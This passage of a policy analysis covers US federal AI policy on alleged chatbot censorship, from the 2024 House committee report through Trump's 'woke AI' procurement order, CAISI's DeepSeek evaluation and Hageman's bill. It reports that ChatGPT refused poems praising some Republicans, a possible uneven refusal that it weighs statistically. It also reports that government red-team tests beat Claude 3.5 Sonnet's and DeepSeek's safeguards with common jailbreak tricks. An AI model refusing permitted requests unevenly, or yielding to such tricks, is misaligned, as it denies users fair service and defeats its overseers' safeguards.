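Lukianoff gave a different example at the hearing. He and his colleagues had asked ChatGPT for a poem about why each member of the committee was the best politician in the country. Among the Republicans, he said, it refused for Jordan and Bishop and wrote only generic poems for Representatives Matt Gaetz and Harriet Hageman. It wrote one for every Democrat. Lukianoff, who described himself as being on the left, called the example comical but thought it showed a bias that would matter more as people relied on AI for decisions.

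The poems Plaskett put into the record include one about each of those four Republicans. Her staff had used ChatGPT 3.5 and asked for a poem on "how", whereas Lukianoff had asked "why". The poems showed that the model could praise the four, but not that it praised them as readily as Democrats. Plaskett submitted only one poem about a Democrat, herself, and didn't say how many attempts her staff had made.

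Lukianoff had expected this reply. He told Bishop that the answers varied between attempts but "consistently" favoured one side, and that he had screenshots. Suppose he tested each of the subcommittee's 21 members once, 12 of them Republicans, and the four poor results fell at random. The chance that all four would fall on Republicans is (12/21) × (11/20) × (10/19) × (9/18), or about 8 percent. That is low enough to justify investigating the pattern, but a coincidence would not be remarkable. A proper test would repeat each request many times with the same wording and model version, and compare how often the model refused for each party.

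Even a clear result would be weak evidence about the government's role. People were already complaining in early 2023 that ChatGPT would write a poem admiring Biden but refused to write one about Trump. That was months before the voluntary commitments and the order, and very soon after NIST published its framework.

### What the AI Safety Institute tested

The committee's objection to early government access to models would be much stronger if officials had used that access to examine how the models answered political questions, but nothing in the institute's public record suggests they did. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the August 2024 announcement of the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, describes joint research on models' capabilities, their safety risks and ways to reduce those risks, and doesn't mention bias or misinformation.

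The wording is broad enough to include them. NIST said the work would cover "a range of risk areas" and build on the order and the voluntary commitments, both of which dealt partly with discrimination. It also said the institute planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, described the purpose only in general terms, as advancing "the science of AI safety".

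The tests that followed were narrower. In November 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published an evaluation of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, that tested its abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. They also tried to get past the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests, and the American testers found that publicly known tricks defeated those safeguards in most cases. On 18 December, the day the committee published its report, the two institutes released an evaluation of the abilities of OpenAI's o1 in the same three fields. Neither evaluation listed bias or misinformation among its subjects.

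The safeguard tests came closest to the committee's concern, since they measured how well a model refuses requests. An administration with different priorities could later have the institute test refusals of other kinds of requests. In these two evaluations, though, the institute mainly tested whether the models could help someone carry out an attack.

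## Federal policy after the order was revoked

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but gave no reason that concerned AI or censorship. The Trump administration's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it as number 59 of the 78 Biden-era actions he cancelled that day. The opening paragraphs criticise diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but do not mention AI. Trump also signed an order against federal censorship that day. In it he accused the Biden administration of coercing social media companies, much as the committee had, but the order's subject was online platforms.

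Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which says the country must develop AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, though he didn't tell them to look for censorship, and he told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of American AI dominance.

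Republicans promised the repeal in their July 2024 platform, five months before the committee published its report in December. As quoted in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, the platform called Biden's order "dangerous" and said it imposed "radical left-wing ideas" on AI. The party offered AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing" instead. The committee's February 2024 hearing could have influenced the platform, but neither the revocation nor Executive Order 14179 cites the committee. The platform's influence is clearer, since Executive Order 14179 also names "human flourishing" as an aim of federal AI policy.

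### NIST's new wording

The phrase appeared again in March 2025, when NIST sent new terms to the outside researchers who worked with the AI Safety Institute. *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, a WIRED article republished by EMEA Tribune, describes the changes. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of its partners, and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also dropped work on authenticating content, tracing its origin and labelling synthetic content. The committee had quoted a NIST passage about tools for these tasks as evidence of censorship.

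Stella Biderman, who runs Eleuther, a nonprofit that worked with the institute, said the changes were "pretty much coming straight from the White House". WIRED couldn't establish who had asked for them or whether they would alter much of the research. Still, the committee's complaint about vague words applies to these changes too. "Ideological bias" is no easier to measure than "harmful bias", and researchers who want to keep working with the government have the same reason to guess what officials mean.

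The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. About a year later, NIST also dropped "safety" from the research consortium's name, according to FedScoop's *A federal AI consortium reemerges with a new name*. The consortium now has six task groups on measuring and evaluating AI, and NIST said it would continue some of its earlier work. These names may change again, because in September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", though some still use the old term, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

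The AI Risk Management Framework has changed less than its critics wanted. In July 2025 the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change from the framework. *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, points out that the framework never specifically mentioned misinformation. The generative AI profile of July 2024 does mention it, and contains the advice on filtering "inappropriate" and "false" content, but the recommendation names only the framework.

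NIST hadn't published a revised framework by August 2026, more than a year later. The online edition of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) carried a notice that a new version was in progress, but its summary still listed fairness, with harmful biases managed, as part of trustworthy AI. The framework's main page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, still offered the generative AI profile. Developers could therefore still follow the guidance that the committee had called pressure to censor. NIST can remove DEI language, but it would have trouble removing bias and fairness altogether, because Congress told it to define both.

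### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, Trump intervened more directly in what chatbots write by signing Executive Order 14319. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), applies when federal agencies buy large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It allows them to buy only models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles".

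The first principle, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where good information is missing. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars a model from manipulating its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". It also bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgements into the model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

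One of Trump's three examples of the problem was a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. This was recognisably Gemini, which was also the committee's main example. Trump didn't cite the committee, and the images had been famous for over a year. He confined the order to what the government buys, and wrote that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" models in the private market.

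Trump's order gives developers some flexibility. They can meet the transparency part of the second principle by disclosing a model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything), its specifications or its test results. Trump also told the White House budget office to avoid being too prescriptive. But contracts must make a vendor pay for removing its model if an agency ends the contract because the vendor broke the terms and didn't fix the problem in a reasonable time. Biden's order had no comparable penalty for a chatbot's political answers.

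*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum of 11 December 2025 from the budget office's director, sets out how agencies should apply the order. It repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its tests, help for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Many developers already publish the first two.

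Agencies that want more information can ask what kinds of output a model's filters block, what instructions its system prompt contains on disputed subjects, how it scored on bias tests, and whether the developer changed it to comply with another government's rules. Vought suggested testing with pairs of prompts on political topics, which is close to the proper test that the ChatGPT poem example lacked. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures, and the memorandum expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. The memorandum exempts national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply it to those systems where practicable.

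The scheme relies heavily on vendors' self-reporting. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised the memorandum for allowing this and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Heavy-handed control of chatbots is therefore less likely, but agencies may also learn little about whether a model is neutral.

Two agencies have since written the principles into contract language, in quite different ways. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, circulated draft terms, and Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The version it issued that autumn mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan or ideological judgements. Vendors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective (Will, 2026, *GSA issued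 an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). A vendor's bill for removing a model is capped at 25 percent of the affected order.

The companies' objections were evidently worth making. But the clause also lets the government suspend a model at any time and run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and "other factors determined by the Government". These test categories are at least as open-ended as anything in NIST's profile, and the government can stop using a product that fails the tests.

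The Pentagon kept closer to Trump's wording. In a memorandum of 20 October 2026, its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, told the armed services that they must comply with the White House directives and gave them template language for tenders and contracts. Pentagon components can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

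### A buyer's terms or pressure on speech

On the day Trump signed the purchasing order, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, called it "patently unconstitutional" in letters to the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies, and urged them to fight it (Office of Sen. Markey, 2025). He argued that companies with federal contracts worth millions or billions of dollars would have strong reasons to keep their chatbots from upsetting the administration, and that nobody could say what "ideological neutrality" meant.

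This is very nearly Jordan's argument about Biden. Both men reason that a company that needs the government's goodwill will censor itself to meet a vague standard. Markey's version is stronger because he could cite a written condition with money attached. But like the committee, he couldn't point to a company that had changed its model in response, at least on the day of the signing. His one example of political training was a post in which Grok wrote that its developer, xAI, had tried to make it appeal to the right. A chatbot's account of its own training is poor evidence, and this one described a choice by xAI rather than government pressure. Markey also counted congressional investigations as pressure on speech, which would include Jordan's.

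The simplest defence is that the government is a customer. An agency that buys a model to summarise benefit claims can insist on accurate summaries, just as it can insist on a particular file format. *Trump's Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues similarly that Trump's measures are unlikely to conflict with the First Amendment because they don't directly regulate how anyone makes or uses a model. But R Street also thought the order contradicted the administration's own view that government should stay out of decisions about speech.

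How far a customer's rights extend is a real legal question, which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein put first in his analysis of the order, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025). The Supreme Court partly answered it in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), holding that the government may decide what it pays for but may not use the money to control what a recipient says outside the funded programme. That case was about grants, and a court might treat purchases differently.

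For chatbots, the distinction depends on how the developer complies. If it gives federal agencies a version with its own system prompt and leaves the public chatbot alone, the order works like an ordinary product specification. If it retrains the model it sells to everybody, the government's terms also change the answers the public gets. Trump's order points towards retraining, because it covers how a model is "developed". Vought's memorandum allows for a separate version, since the features an agency can ask about include system instructions that customers adjust themselves.

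Defenders can also argue that neutrality isn't a viewpoint, since the ban on partisan judgements applies to both right and left, and a vendor can keep its judgements if users can see them. That is a fair reading of the second principle alone, but it is harder to defend given the rest of the order, where Trump lists "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism" as examples of what has gone wrong and names no right-wing idea. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, made this objection in an article that Jewish World Review republished. He thought a First Amendment challenge was possible, depending on how agencies applied the order. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* goes further and describes a shift from condemning online censorship to demanding it.

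Trump's own remarks make the buyer's defence look less complete. At the signing he urged every American company to reject "poisonous Marxism" in technology, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). His appeal included companies that sold nothing to the government. Under *Vullo* a president may try to persuade, and Trump threatened no one in that sentence. But a defender of the committee's theory would find it hard to treat Jeff Zients's promise to use "every lever" as pressure and this remark as harmless.

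Greg Lukianoff, the committee's own witness and the president of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), was also wary of the new order. The R Street Institute quotes him as saying that things "always get hairy" once officials start deciding what such principles mean. This is milder than calling the order unconstitutional, but it is consistent with his 2024 testimony.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek

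The tests that the AI Safety Institute published under Biden didn't cover political content, though the committee had feared they might. The institute was later renamed CAISI, and its evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, released on 30 September 2025, did measure political answers.

CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, partly on "politically sensitive questions", according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). NIST (2025) reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. DeepSeek's V3.1 did so in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Most of the evaluation covered security and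 performance. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

This is worth measuring because China's government restricts what its companies' chatbots may write, and the test looked for the effects of that censorship. DeepSeek had also already released the models, and CAISI had no power over the company. But to produce the score, a federal body had to decide which political claims were misleading and count how often a model made them. It also ran the same questions on American models for comparison. If NIST had scored chatbots on "misinformation" this way in 2024, the committee would surely have made it the centre of its report.

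CAISI has used the method at least once more, in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model. NIST's account of that evaluation includes a "CCP alignment score." A later NIST report on DeepSeek V4 lists five technical fields for its capability tests and no political ones.

### What became of the four recommendations

The committee's first recommendation was to keep federal officials out of private decisions about algorithms and training data when those decisions concern misinformation or bias. Trump partly followed it by revoking Biden's order, but he then contradicted it with the purchasing order, which sets conditions on those decisions for any developer that wants federal business.

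The administration largely carried out the second, an end to federal funding for research connected with censorship. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants, including many for studying misinformation. It said it would no longer support work against misinformation if that work could be used to infringe Americans' protected speech. It did this by changing its own priorities, so a later administration could change them back.

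The government has taken steps toward the third, a ban on working with foreign bodies on AI rules that would lead to censorship at home, but has not adopted a general ban. No one from the AI Safety Institute was in the American delegation to the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and Vought's memorandum lets agencies ask about changes made for foreign regulators. The committee raised the same concern in its subpoena of OpenAI, in which Jordan argued that foreign rules on harmful content are "generally global in scope", Bloomberg Government reported. In its March 2026 letters to OpenAI, xAI and eight other companies, the committee also told them to preserve auto-deleting messages from European officials.

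Federal policy most closely matched the committee's fourth recommendation, to avoid needless regulation. The revocation removed the presidential instruction behind the reporting requirement for large models. Congress did less, and CSET notes that a proposed moratorium on state AI laws failed after pushback.

### Hageman's bill

Representative Harriet Hageman, a former member of the subcommittee, made the clearest direct use of the December 2024 report when she introduced the Preventing AI Censorship Act on 11 June 2026. The bill would let American citizens sue federal employees who violate their First Amendment rights through AI. Her office's announcement, *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026), cites the report as finding that the Biden administration was "coercing developers to suppress content". That overstates the report's findings,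 because the committee didn't identify a developer that had changed a model on an official's demand.

The announcement also relies on Trump's National Policy Framework for AI of March 2026, a set of legislative proposals for Congress. According to Hageman, these included stopping the government from coercing AI providers to alter content for partisan or ideological reasons, and giving people a way to seek redress when agencies censor them on AI platforms. The first proposal closely resembles the committee's first recommendation. Hageman presents her bill as carrying out both proposals.

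The bill would cover a federal employee who tries to get an AI provider to do any of the following:

- suppress or alter a model's output because of viewpoint, ideology or religious belief
- change training data, model weights or operating settings to filter or distort expression by viewpoint
- deny or degrade a person's access because of their views or political affiliation
- collect or disclose information about a person's prompts in order to monitor or penalise lawful expression

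It would apply whether the employee coerces, compels, directs, induces or encourages the provider. That goes far beyond *Vullo*, which left officials free to persuade. It would make proving a threat, the committee's hardest problem, much less important. But a citizen would still have to show an injury, and after *Murthy* that probably means connecting an official's words to a change in the answers they received.

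The list, read literally, would also cover officials who carry out the purchasing order. A contracting officer who asked a vendor to stop its model from presenting systemic racism as fact would be encouraging a provider to alter output because of ideology. Hageman cites that order with approval and treats her bill as a remedy for the same problem, so she presumably doesn't intend the bill to cover those officials. A court would have to decide whether a request to remove one viewpoint counts as restoring neutrality.

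There is no public sign that the House has voted on the bill. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.
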